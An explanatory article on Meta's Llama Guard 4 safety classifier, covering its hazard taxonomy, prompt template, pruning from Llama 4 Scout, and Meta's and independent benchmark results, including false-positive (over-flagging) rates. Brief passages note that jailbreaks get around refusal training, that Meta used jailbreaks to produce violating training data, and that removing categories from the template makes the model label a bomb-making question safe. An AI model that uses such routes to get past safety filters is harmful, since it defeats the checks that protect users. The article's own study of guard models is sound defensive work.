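# Llama Guard 4: Meta's safety classifier for text and images

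## What Llama Guard 4 is and how it judges a conversation

Llama Guard 4 is an AI model that screens conversations between people and chatbots. Meta released it on 29 April 2025. It reads a conversation, which may include images, and labels the last message "safe" or "unsafe". An "unsafe" label comes with one or more codes from a list of 14 hazards, such as violent crimes or hate. The model has 12 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Meta publishes them for download, so developers can run the model on their own hardware.

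A guard model classifies what goes into or comes out of another AI model as safe or unsafe. That other model is usually a large language model (LLM), which writes the replies users see. Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models for download, gave this weakness as the reason for guard models in its post on the release of Llama Guard 4. Because the guard model is separate, a developer can replace it or change its rules without changing the main LLM.

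### Input and output filtering

Input filtering means classifying the user's prompt before the main model answers it, so an unsafe prompt never reaches that model. Output filtering means classifying the main model's response before the user sees it.

Meta compares input and output filtering in its model card, the technical description that accompanies the model and that NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces. Input filtering catches unsafe content before the main model generates anything, but it also blocks prompts that the main model would have handled well. For example, a user who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed may be a careful parent, and a good assistant would reply with a warning. An input filter that flags the question prevents that reply, whereas an output filter lets the assistant answer and then checks the answer. Output filtering delays replies,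 since the service has to hold text back during the check, and it wastes the computation used to generate any reply it rejects.

In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta gives no figures for this comparison and warns that other developers may see different results. A service can run both filters, which takes two classifier calls per exchange. On its *Llama Protections* page, Meta recommends checking all inputs and outputs, and says that no single guardrail prevents every risk.

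### Measuring the errors

A guard model can miss unsafe messages and flag safe ones. A small example shows how four measures of these errors relate. Suppose a tester has 1,000 messages, 100 unsafe and 900 safe, and the guard model flags 70 of the unsafe messages and 90 of the safe ones.

- Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the classifier flags: 70/100, or 70%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly safe items that it wrongly flags: 90/900, or 10%.
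- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 70/160, or about 44%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P+R), here about 0.54. A low value of either one pulls it down.

Precision and F1 depend on how common unsafe messages are in the test set. If the same guard model, with the same recall and false positive rate, is given 1,000 messages of which only 10 are unsafe, it flags 7 unsafe messages and 99 safe ones. Precision falls to about 7% and F1 to 0.12. F1 scores from two test sets with different mixes of safe and unsafe items are therefore hard to compare, and a developer whose users are mostly harmless should look at the false positive rate first.

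### Release and predecessors

Meta released Llama Guard 4 at LlamaCon, its first conference for developers who use its Llama models. Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025) lists it with Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detects prompt attacks, and LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard models. Llama Guard 4 accompanies the Llama 4 models Scout and Maverick, which had come out about three weeks earlier, on 5 April (iClarified, *Meta Launches New Llama 4 Herd AI Models*, 2025). Meta made the guard model by cutting down Scout.

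Meta's documentation series *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes three versions of the previous generation, Llama Guard 3. The 8B and 1B versions, named for their billions of parameters, read only text. The 11B-Vision version read text with a single image per prompt, and Meta directed developers to the other two for text alone. The series' Llama Guard 4 entry presents the new model as a drop-in replacement for both the 8B and 11B-Vision versions, including in systems built on the older Llama 3 models. Meta still sees a use for the 1B version on edge devices such as phones, where Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is too large.

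### The hazard taxonomy

The hazard taxonomy is the list of categories that defines what counts as unsafe. Meta based 13 of the 14 categories on a list from MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks for AI. Meta added the last one, S14, for LLMs that can run code, and applies it to text only.

| Code | Category | What it covers, in the model card |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Terrorism, murder, assault, kidnapping, cruelty to animals |
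| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, threats, hacking, drug and weapons offences |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Sex trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Content that describes or encourages the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | Verifiable falsehoods likely to harm a living person's reputation |
| S6 | Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; claims that dangerous things are safe |
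| S7 | Privacy | Nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's security |
| S8 | Intellectual property | Possible violations of a third party's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons |
| S10 | Hate | Content that demeans people for traits such as race, religion or disability |
| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement of suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
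| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | Factual errors about how, when or where to vote |
| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Denial of service attacks, escapes from the isolated environment where code runs |

Some of these categories include content that isn't dangerous in the ordinary sense. Under S6, even sound medical advice is a violation if it is specialized enough. The definitions describe what a chatbot's response should not contain, but Llama Guard 4 uses the same list to classify users' prompts. A request for bomb-making instructions doesn't contain those instructions, so an input filter has to treat the request as if it did.

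Meta publishes a second wording of the categories for use in prompts, which differs slightly from the wording in the model card. The prompt wording omits prostitution from S3 and adds negative stereotypes to S10 and depictions of nude adults to S12. A borderline message can therefore be a violation under one wording but not the other.

MLCommons' own list has since changed. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* MLCommons lists 12 hazard categories for version 1.1 of AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chat systems. Meta has 13 because it keeps a separate category for elections, S13, while the paper on version 1.0, *AILuminate*, places election advice under specialized advice, together with financial, health and legal advice. MLCommons has no category for code interpreter abuse. An earlier draft of the benchmark had 13 categories, like Meta's list, as Mattson (2024) reported in *Introducing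 v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*.

### The prompt, step by step

Llama Guard 4 is itself an LLM and produces its verdict as text. To get one, a developer's software fills in a template, which Meta lays out in five parts:

1. A task line asks for a check for unsafe content in either "User" or "Agent" messages. "User" gives input filtering and "Agent" gives output filtering.
2. The category list follows, between two plain-text tags that mark its beginning and end. It can hold just the codes and names, or a full description of each category.
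3. The conversation comes next, between another pair of tags, with each turn labelled User or Agent.
4. An instruction asks for an assessment of only the last message from the chosen role.
5. The template ends with the answer format. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the violated categories, for example "S1,S2".

To filter inputs, the developer must leave the main model's response out of the conversation. To filter outputs, the developer must include both the user's message and the response, because the response's meaning depends on the message. For example, "Mix them in equal parts" is harmless after a question about paint but may be harmful after a question about explosives.

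In Meta's sample conversation, a user asks what colour an apple is and then what colour the sky is. The guard model judges only the reply about the sky and uses the earlier turns as context. To check every message, a service therefore has to call the model at each turn.

The answer does not include a score, so a developer who finds the filter too strict cannot raise a threshold without reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". The sample code from Hugging Face does not retrieve these probabilities. It has the model generate at most ten tokens (the small units into which the model breaks its input and output), choosing the most likely one at each step.

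### How images enter the prompt

Images become tokens too. The software cuts an image into tiles of 336×336 pixels, then shrinks the whole image to the same size and appends it as a global tile. The local tiles preserve detail, such as small lettering on a sign, and the global tile preserves the layout. An image of 672×672 pixels gives four local tiles and one global tile.

Most images do not divide evenly into tiles. The documentation of MaxText, an open-source library with its own version of the Llama 4 image software, gives the example of an image 536 pixels high and 640 wide. The software fits it to 672×672 and again produces four local tiles and one global tile. By default, the library can use grids of up to 16 local tiles.

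The grid of tiles determines how many tokens an image adds to the prompt. Each tile becomes P patch tokens. One separator token follows each local tile, and three more tokens mark the start of the image, the switch to the global tile and the end. A grid of h rows and w columns therefore takes (hw + 1)P + hw + 3 tokens. MaxText's example uses a two-by-two grid and P = 4, which gives 5×4 + 4 + 3 = 27 tokens. An image smaller than a single tile needs no separators, according to the Llama 4 entry in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. In a conversation with several large images, patch tokens may make up most of the guard model's input.

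### Editing the category list

Since the policy is part of the prompt, a developer can change it without retraining the model. Hugging Face demonstrated this with the question "how do I make a bomb?". With the full list of categories, Llama Guard 4 returned "unsafe" and the code S9, indiscriminate weapons. When Hugging Face excluded S1, S2 and S9, the model returned "safe" for the same question.

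The question and the model were unchanged, but the software had left those three categories out of the template, so the list no longer had an entry that fitted a bomb. Hugging Face does not explain why it removed three categories when the first verdict named only one. A likely reason is that S1, which covers terrorism, or S2, which covers weapons crimes, might still have applied to the question once S9 was gone.

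A verdict of "safe" therefore means that the model found no violation of the categories it was given. A medical service can drop S6, for example, and a publisher of adult fiction can drop S12. But a careless edit to the category list can leave many violations undetected, and a log of "safe" verdicts is of little use unless the developer keeps the list with it.

The bomb example covers only the deletion of a category, which is the easiest kind of edit, and it uses a single prompt. Meta also invites developers to rewrite the category descriptions or add their own categories, with or without examples. These edits are harder for the model because it has to apply a rule that may differ from the ones in its training data. The bomb example doesn't show whether the model can do this reliably.

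### Documented limits on use

Meta sets three limits on the use of images. Llama Guard 4 is designed to evaluate an image together with text, not alone. The accompanying text should be in English, although the model card also covers French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai for prompts without images. Meta does not support the evaluation of images made with generative AI.

Meta rules out using the model on AI-generated images and gives no reason. Readers could miss this limit because Hugging Face introduced the model as a detector of inappropriate images and text in both inputs and outputs, which could seem to include pictures that an image generator produces. Even a service that only accepts uploads will have trouble respecting the limit, because it often cannot tell which pictures came from a generator. Meta had already stated all three limits, in nearly the same words,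 for Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision, so they may be carried-over text more than findings about the new model.

The model card also warns that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require up-to-date facts that the model lacks. Meta advises using more complex systems where these hazards matter most. Meta tested mostly with prompts that contained a few images, typically three, so performance with many more is uncertain. It also acknowledges that adversarial prompts may bypass the classifier.

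### Licence, hosting and current status

Meta releases Llama Guard 4 under the Llama 4 Community License, which allows broad commercial use with conditions. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a developer who distributes a product containing the model must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama".

The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Meta's multimodal Llama 4 models, which take images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Llama Guard 4 takes images and is released under the Llama 4 licence, so the restriction appears to cover it. If so, a company in Lyon could use another firm's product that contains Llama Guard 4 but could not build one. A company based outside the EU may sell such a product in the EU and have its EU staff work on it.

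The model runs on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, according to Hugging Face. The fit is tight, because the parameters alone take up about 24 GB at two bytes each, the format in the sample code. Developers without such hardware can pay a hosting company such as DeepInfra, whose *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page listed a price of $0.18 per million tokens in May 2026.

Support elsewhere has been uneven. Groq records in *Model Deprecation* that it moved its customers from Llama Guard 3 8B to Llama Guard 4 in June 2025, then shut Llama Guard 4 down on 5 March 2026. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard-20b instead, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons from a policy the developer writes. That model reads only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so Groq customers who screened images lost that function in the switch. Mozilla's guardrail library supports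 Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4. Its developers explain on the *Llama Guard* page that the newer model needs image-processing software the library does not include, and that the library's check accepts only text anyway.

Meta does not appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. In August 2026, the menu beside its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page still listed it and no later version. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta moved away from its open Llama strategy in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a proprietary model. Meta published another open-weight model that August, but Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a general model for running AI agents on local machines, with no guard model alongside it.

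## How Meta built the model and what its own tests found

Meta built Llama Guard 4 by deleting almost nine-tenths of Llama 4 Scout and training the rest to classify conversations. In Meta's test on English text, the model flagged 69% of the unsafe responses and 11% of the safe ones.

### Pruning Scout

Scout is a transformer, the standard design for LLMs. It has 48 layers, each with two main parts. The attention part combines information from different tokens, and the feedforward part then processes each token separately.

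Scout's feedforward part is a mixture of experts. Each layer holds seventeen feedforward blocks, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. For each token, a small component called a router also picks one of the other sixteen, the routed experts, and the layer adds the two experts' outputs.

Meta deleted all the routed experts and routers, according to the model card that DeepInfra reproduces. It kept the shared expert in each layer as a dense feedforward block, whose parameters all process every token. Meta also kept Scout's tokenizer and its vision encoder, the component that turns images into tokens. Like Scout, Llama Guard 4 uses early fusion, which means that one transformer processes image and text tokens together from its first layer.

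Meta started from the pre-trained version of Scout, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Scout's pre-training used about 40 trillion tokens and 5 million GPU-hours, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's published details. Pruning let Meta reuse some of that training in a much smaller model, which Meta did not pre-train further.

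### Counting the parameters

Scout's published dimensions show where the reduction came from. According to Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation, the text model represents each token as a vector of 5,120 numbers, each expert is 8,192 units wide, and the vocabulary has 202,048 tokens. FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, lists the vision encoder's dimensions on its page for a miniature test copy of Scout.

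Each expert consists of three matrices of 5,120 × 8,192 numbers, or 125.8 million parameters in total. The attention part of each layer has 62.9 million parameters. The model also has two tables of 202,048 × 5,120 numbers, one to turn tokens into vectors and one to turn vectors back into tokens.

| Part | Calculation | Scout, billions | Llama Guard 4, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48 × 62.9 million | 3.0 | 3.0 |
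| Shared experts | 48 × 125.8 million | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Routed experts | 48 × 16 × 125.8 million | 96.6 | 0 |
| Token tables | 2 × 202,048 × 5,120 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Vision encoder and its connection to the text model | 34 layers, 1,408 numbers per vector | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 108.6 | 12.0 |

The routers have about 4 million parameters altogether, too few to show up in the table. The totals match Meta's figures of 109 billion and 12 billion, so the deleted experts account for essentially all of the reduction.

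The saving is mostly in memory. At two bytes per parameter, Scout needs about 217 GB and Llama Guard 4 needs 24 GB. The saving in computation is smaller because Scout already used only one routed expert per token. A text token passes through about 17 billion parameters in Scout and 11 billion in Llama Guard 4, roughly a third fewer.

On the 24 GB processor that Hugging Face named, the weights leave little or no room for the prompt. For each token, each of the 48 attention layers stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers, or about 0.2 MB in total, so a prompt of 5,000 tokens adds about 1 GB. Each image tile becomes 144 patch tokens, so five images of 672×672 pixels take 3,635 tokens, or about 0.7 GB.

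Storing the weights less precisely is one way around the limit. Red Hat AI published a version that uses four bits for most of the text model's weights, which reduces the total to about 10.5 GB by the count above. In Red Hat AI's comparison on 39 text test sets, average F1 fell from 0.671 to 0.665, but the loss was uneven. On a test set of stereotypes, recall fell from 42% to 37%.

### What pruning may have cost

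Each feedforward layer in Scout added two outputs together, and pruning removed one of them. The later layers had been trained on the sum, so the pruned model needed retraining to be useful, and Meta relied on the safety training alone for this.

Other research suggests that deleting experts can hurt a model's performance. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes experiments that removed rarely used experts and kept the most active ones, including one version that made the model dense. Performance dropped substantially. The rarely used experts held fragments of specialist knowledge spread across them.

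Meta's pruning was more drastic in one respect, since it removed every routed expert, common or rare. But it kept the shared expert, which had processed every token and so probably held much of what Scout used most often. A safety classifier also needs less knowledge than a general assistant, though it does need some specialist knowledge, such as the ingredients of a nerve agent or slang for a drug. The routed experts may have held part of that.

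A developer can try to recover ability lost in pruning through distillation, which trains the small model to imitate the large one. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) combines pruning with distillation. Meta's model card doesn't describe any distillation from Scout. It also doesn't compare Llama Guard 4 with a safety classifier built on the full Scout, so the effect of pruning on performance is unknown.

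### Training data

Meta trained the pruned model on a blend of data from Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision, plus new examples.

The English text data goes back to the first Llama Guard. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, Meta took prompts from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, and had Llama 2 and Llama 3 respond to them. For the 8B model, Meta added multilingual conversations and examples of tool use. It also included harmless prompts that LLMs are likely to refuse, to reduce false positives. For code interpreter abuse, it had one LLM write safe and unsafe requests and another LLM without safety training carry them out.

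For the image data, people wrote prompts to go with pictures, and Meta's in-house Llama models wrote both harmless and violating responses. Meta used jailbreaks to get the violating ones. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* says that humans or Llama 3.1 405B, a large general-purpose model, labelled the data. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* lists the labelling method for Llama Guard 4 as "Human", which seems incomplete because its training data includes data from the older vision model.

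Llama Guard 4 may also have learned a rule from the older image data that the hazard taxonomy does not spell out. Meta trained the 11B-Vision model to treat a response as unsafe if it identifies a real person from a picture. If Llama Guard 4's training data includes those examples, the model may flag a response just for naming a celebrity in a photograph.

The new data consists of examples with multiple images, mostly two to five, and multilingual text, some written by expert annotators and some translated from English. Translation is an easy way to cover more languages, but translated examples are unlikely to contain many local slurs or euphemisms. In the full training data, text-only examples outnumber those with images by roughly three to one. Meta does not give the total number of examples.

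### Meta's results

Meta tested the model's output filtering on an in-house test set. The table gives recall, false positive rate and F1, in that order, as percentages. Meta published Llama Guard 4's scores and the changes from Llama Guard 3. Subtracting the changes gives the older models' scores, which may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Test | Llama Guard 4 | Change, in points | Llama Guard 3, reconstructed |
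|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69 / 11 / 61 | +4 / −3 / +8 | 65 / 14 / 53 |
| Multilingual text | 43 / 3 / 51 | −2 / −1 / 0 | 45 / 4 / 51 |
| Single image | 41 / 9 / 38 | +10 / 0 / +8 | 31 / 9 / 30 |
| Multiple images | 61 / 9 / 52 | +20 / −1 / +17 | 41 / 10 / 35 |

The older model is the 8B version in the text tests and the 11B-Vision version in the image tests. The scores are equally weighted averages over categories S1 to S13, except in the multilingual row, which averages seven languages. Meta gives no score for S14, code interpreter abuse, which is the only category it added itself.

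The clearest improvement on text is in English, where the new model catches more unsafe responses and wrongly flags fewer safe ones. Llama Guard 4 still misses 31% of unsafe responses in English, 57% in other languages and 59% in conversations with a single image.

Meta does not report precision (P), but it can be calculated from recall (R) and F1 with the formula P = F1 × R / (2R − F1). For English, that is 0.61 × 0.69 / (1.38 − 0.61), or about 55%. The same calculation gives about 63% for multilingual text, 45% for multiple images and 35% for single images, which means that roughly two out of three flags on the single-image test were wrong.

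These figures are approximate because Meta averaged the scores over categories, and the average of F1 scores differs from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. For example, if a classifier has 90% precision in two categories but recall of 90% in one and 10% in the other, its average recall is 50% and its average F1 is 54%. The formula then gives a precision of 59% rather than 90%. Uneven scores can only lower the estimate, so apart from rounding, the true average precision is at least as high as these figures and could be well above them.

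### An example with 100,000 messages

In practice, precision also depends on how common unsafe messages are. The English scores imply that about 16% of Meta's test items were unsafe, but a service with mostly harmless users would have a far smaller share. Suppose a service checks 100,000 messages, 1% of them unsafe, and the English rates apply.

- Of the 1,000 unsafe messages, Llama Guard 4 flags 690 and misses 310.
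- Of the 99,000 safe messages, it wrongly flags 10,890.

Only about 6% of the 11,580 flags are correct, so a service that blocked every flagged message would block about 16 harmless ones for each harmful one. Llama Guard 3 8B, at its reconstructed rates, would do worse on both counts, catching 650 unsafe messages and wrongly flagging 13,860 safe ones. At Llama Guard 4's rates, at least 14% of messages would have to be unsafe for more than half of its flags to be correct.

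Error rates in real use could differ considerably from those in Meta's tests. A safety test often includes safe items that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how poisons work. Most real messages, about things like recipes or homework, are easier to recognize as safe. If the false positive rate on such traffic were 1%, the service would wrongly flag 990 messages instead of 10,890. Recall could be lower than in the tests if users disguise their requests.

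Meta gives each hazard category equal weight, so indiscriminate weapons count as much as specialized advice (S6). On a health website, medical questions would far outnumber questions about nerve gas, so the overall error rate would depend mostly on the error rate for S6.

A developer can check precision by having people review a sample of flagged messages. Recall is harder to measure. In the example, only 310 of the 88,420 unflagged messages are unsafe, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would expect to find three or four.

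### Comparing it with Llama Guard 3

Meta claims that Llama Guard 4 "matches or exceeds the overall performance" of its predecessors. The table mostly supports this, but multilingual recall fell by two points. The false positive rate also fell, so F1 stayed level. The new multilingual data and Scout's pre-training on 200 languages did not produce a measurable gain in F1. Performance in a single language could also have declined more than the average. Scores varied by language in Meta's earlier tests of Llama Guard 3 8B, where F1 ranged from 0.83 in Thai to 0.94 in French.

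In the test with multiple images, Meta gave Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision only the last image of each conversation because that model is limited to one. The older model therefore could not detect harmful content that depended on an earlier image. The 20-point gain in recall is real for developers whose users send several images, but it does not show how much better Llama Guard 4 is at judging an image it receives.

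The single-image test is a better guide to that. Recall rose by ten points and the false positive rate did not change. Part of the gain may come from sharper input, since the older model shrinks every image to 224×224 pixels, while the new one uses 336×336 tiles.

Llama Guard 4 also scored higher on multiple images than on single ones, probably because the multi-image test contained more obvious violations. The older model's recall was higher on that test too, at 41% against 31%, even though it received only one image in both tests.

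All of these results are for output filtering. Meta states that Llama Guard 4 also roughly matches or exceeds the older models on input filtering, but gives no figures. For images, input and output results could differ widely. In an earlier test, Meta found that Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision had 92% recall on responses but only 62% on prompts. Meta said this was because prompts with images are often ambiguous. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the answer may depend on which object the user means.

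The test set is private. NVIDIA lists the collection and labelling methods for the test data as "Undisclosed", and Meta does not give the number of items, so small changes are hard to interpret. If the test set had 500 unsafe items, for example, a recall of 69% would have a margin of error of about four points, as large as the English gain.

Meta's earlier model cards show how much the choice of test set matters. They report output-filtering scores for the same Llama Guard 3 models on older in-house tests:

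| Model and test | Earlier model card | Reconstructed from the new table |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, English text | 93 / 4 / 94 | 65 / 14 / 53 |
| 8B, multilingual text | 81 / 3 / 86 | 45 / 4 / 51 |
| 11B-Vision, single image | 92 / 2 / 94 | 31 / 9 / 30 |

The new averages give each category equal weight, but that explains little of the drop. The earlier card for the vision model lists F1 for all 13 categories, and their unweighted average is 88%, far above 30%. The new tests probably have harder examples or stricter labels, so comparing Llama Guard 4's F1 of 61% with the 94% on the earlier card doesn't show that the new model is worse.

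Meta left other companies' models out of the table because their safety policies differ. By the same reasoning, a test built on Meta's own policy should favour Llama Guard 4. Meta acknowledged in the card for Llama Guard 3 8B that a model should do better on a test that matches its own policy.

### Categories that need current facts

Meta calls Llama Guard 4 a good baseline for general use, but warns that judging defamation (S5), intellectual property (S8) and elections (S13) can require up-to-date facts. A classifier can recognize a threat from its wording, but under Meta's definitions, a response violates S13 only if it gives false information about voting. Whether "The registration deadline is 5 October" is correct depends on the state and the year. Likewise, a statement that a politician was convicted of fraud violates S5 only if it is false.

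Scout's pre-training data ends in August 2024, according to *The Llama 4 Herd*. Meta did no further pre-training, so Llama Guard 4 could have learned of later events only from its safety training, which was not designed to teach it news. A more complex system could look up the deadline or the court record before judging the response.

Meta does not publish Llama Guard 4's scores for individual categories, so the size of this weakness is unknown. In the older image test, Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision had an F1 of 0.97 on defamation and 0.96 on elections, among its best results. Those scores are surprisingly high for categories that supposedly need current facts. The test may have used falsehoods that were easy to recognize without them. If so, high scores would not show that a guard model can catch a plausible false claim about last week's news.

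## Independent tests on English text

On most public test sets of English text, Llama Guard 4 scores a little below Llama Guard 3 8B, the model it replaces. Two research teams separately measured a gap of two to four points in average F1. Llama Guard 4 usually ranks in the lower half against other companies' guard models, partly because some of the content labeled unsafe in some tests falls outside Meta's hazard taxonomy.

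### Llama Guard 3 against Llama Guard 4

Alibaba's Qwen team tested both models for its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces the team's own guard models. The table gives F1 scores on English text as percentages.

| Test set | Prompts: Llama Guard 3 8B / 4 | Responses: Llama Guard 3 8B / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 53.8 / 51.3 | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.5 / 73.5 | – |
| Aegis | 71.5 / 67.8 | – |
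| Aegis 2.0 | 76.4 / 70.6 | 66.1 / 63.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 / 98.0 | – |
| HarmBench | 99.0 / 97.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 76.4 / 73.0 | 69.5 / 66.4 |
| SafeRLHF | – | 45.2 / 42.5 |
| BeaverTails | – | 67.9 / 68.6 |
| XSTest | – | 89.8 / 88.9 |
| Think | – | 72.0 / 59.3 |
| Average | 79.4 / 75.9 | 70.7 / 67.5 |

Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its predecessor on all seven prompt sets and on six of the seven response sets. The prompt scores help fill a gap in Meta's evidence, since the model card that NVIDIA hosts has no figures for input filtering. A loss of 3.5 points might still fit Meta's claim that Llama Guard 4 "roughly matches or exceeds" the earlier model.

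A small change in F1 can reflect a larger change in the number of misses. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so precision is 100% and recall equals F1/(2 − F1). Recall therefore fell from about 98% to 95%, and the share of harmful requests that the model missed rose from about 2% to more than 5%.

The largest drop, almost 13 points, came on Think. The Qwen team built this set from the output of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and had the results labelled by hand. Without Think, the average on responses falls by only 1.6 points.

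### Two papers with the same scores

Two later papers report lower scores for Llama Guard 4 than for rival models, but neither includes a new measurement of it. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) gives Llama Guard 4 an average F1 of 72.4 on prompts and 60.3 on responses, compared with 76.2 and 62.2 for Llama Guard 3 8B. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama Guard 4 averages of 82.5 on prompts and 70.8 on responses.

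On individual English test sets, every score these papers report for Llama Guard and WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, matches the Qwen team's to the decimal. The scores were far more likely copied than reproduced exactly in two separate experiments. Llama Guard 4's prompt averages of 72.4, 75.9 and 82.5 differ only because each paper uses a different selection of test sets. Zaratiana and colleagues, for example, leave out ToxicChat, where Llama Guard 4 had its lowest prompt score.

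Both papers also introduce guard models of their own. Wang works for OpenGuardrails, and Zaratiana and colleagues work for Fastino Labs.

### A second measurement

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran the released Llama Guard models themselves while testing their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard. Across six test sets, Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 78.1 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.8. The newer model again did better only on BeaverTails. Llama Guard 4's F1 scores on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, BeaverTails and XSTest responses were within 1.2 points of the Qwen team's, so they replicate those results.

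The exception is SafeRLHF, on which Lek and colleagues measured an F1 of 87.6 for Llama Guard 4, about twice the Qwen team's 42.5. Their score for Llama Guard 3 was also higher by a similar amount, which suggests that the teams prepared the dataset differently. Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, then sampled 1,000 pairs.

This discrepancy also casts doubt on the rankings in the two papers that copied scores. On SafeRLHF, Wang and Li's model scored 95.4 and GLiGuard scored 84.5, while the copied scores for other guard models range from 42.5 to 70.5. The new models may have been tested on an easier version of the set.

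A different threshold would probably not close the gap between the two Llama Guards. Lek and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. It fell from 87.3 to 84.1, so Llama Guard 4 is worse at ranking unsafe messages above safe ones.

Llama Guard 4 is often confident when it is wrong, which is also a problem for developers who want to set their own threshold. Its negative log-likelihood, an error measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. None of the other 11 models exceeded 0.65.

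Llama Guard 3 and 4 both produce relatively few false positives. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of them and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5.2%, compared with 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 23% for WildGuard. A service with mostly harmless users could reasonably prefer either Llama Guard model, even though Qwen3Guard and WildGuard have higher F1 scores.

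Llama Guard 4 did improve on Llama Guard 3 in one respect. An unsafe prompt is less likely to make it flag a safe response. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A good output filter should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 21 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4.

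### Results by domain

Results are more mixed on *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test based on more than 150 policy documents, including laws, platform rules and professional guidelines. The researchers had LLMs with weak or no safety training write messages that broke specific rules, then produced harmless counterparts on the same topics. The table gives F1 for three generations of Llama Guard.

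| Domain | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: messaging | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| Social media: communities | 60.9 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Social media: streaming | 55.6 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| EU AI Act | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| Human resources: service companies | 52.5 | 27.4 | 36.3 |
| Human resources: customer-facing companies | 52.1 | 26.8 | 39.9 |
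| Finance | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Law | 62.2 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Education | 44.7 | 28.6 | 33.5 |
| Code generation | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

Llama Guard 4 beat Llama Guard 3 8B in ten of the twelve result columns, with the largest gain in code generation. But Llama Guard 2 beat Llama Guard 4 in nine, all of them outside social media.

Llama Guard 4 caught less than 4% of violations of the two EU laws. Its hazard taxonomy has no category for manipulative AI systems, which the AI Act prohibits, and its privacy category is much narrower than the GDPR. These gaps make low scores unsurprising, but Llama Guard 3 has the same categories and did far better. Llama Guard 4 may apply the categories more literally and so catch fewer violations that fall outside them.

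Kang and colleagues also compared the generations of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules, which should fit Meta's policy better. Average F1 across 23 categories rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for Llama Guard 4, but F1 on hate speech fell from 0.78 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.73 for Llama Guard 4. The team's affiliations include Virtue AI, an AI security company, but the comparison does not include any of its models.

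### Meta's argument against comparisons

Meta leaves rival guard models out of its results because each follows its own policy. The Qwen team also describes conflicting policies as a problem, and it gave its models a third label, "controversial", for borderline content. A developer can treat that label as safe or unsafe. The team's own averages use whichever option scored better on each test set, and its largest model averaged 90.0 on English prompts. A real service would have to choose one option in advance. With the option fixed, the same model averages 83.9 or 84.3 on six of the seven sets in Wang and Li's table, barely ahead of WildGuard's 83.6.

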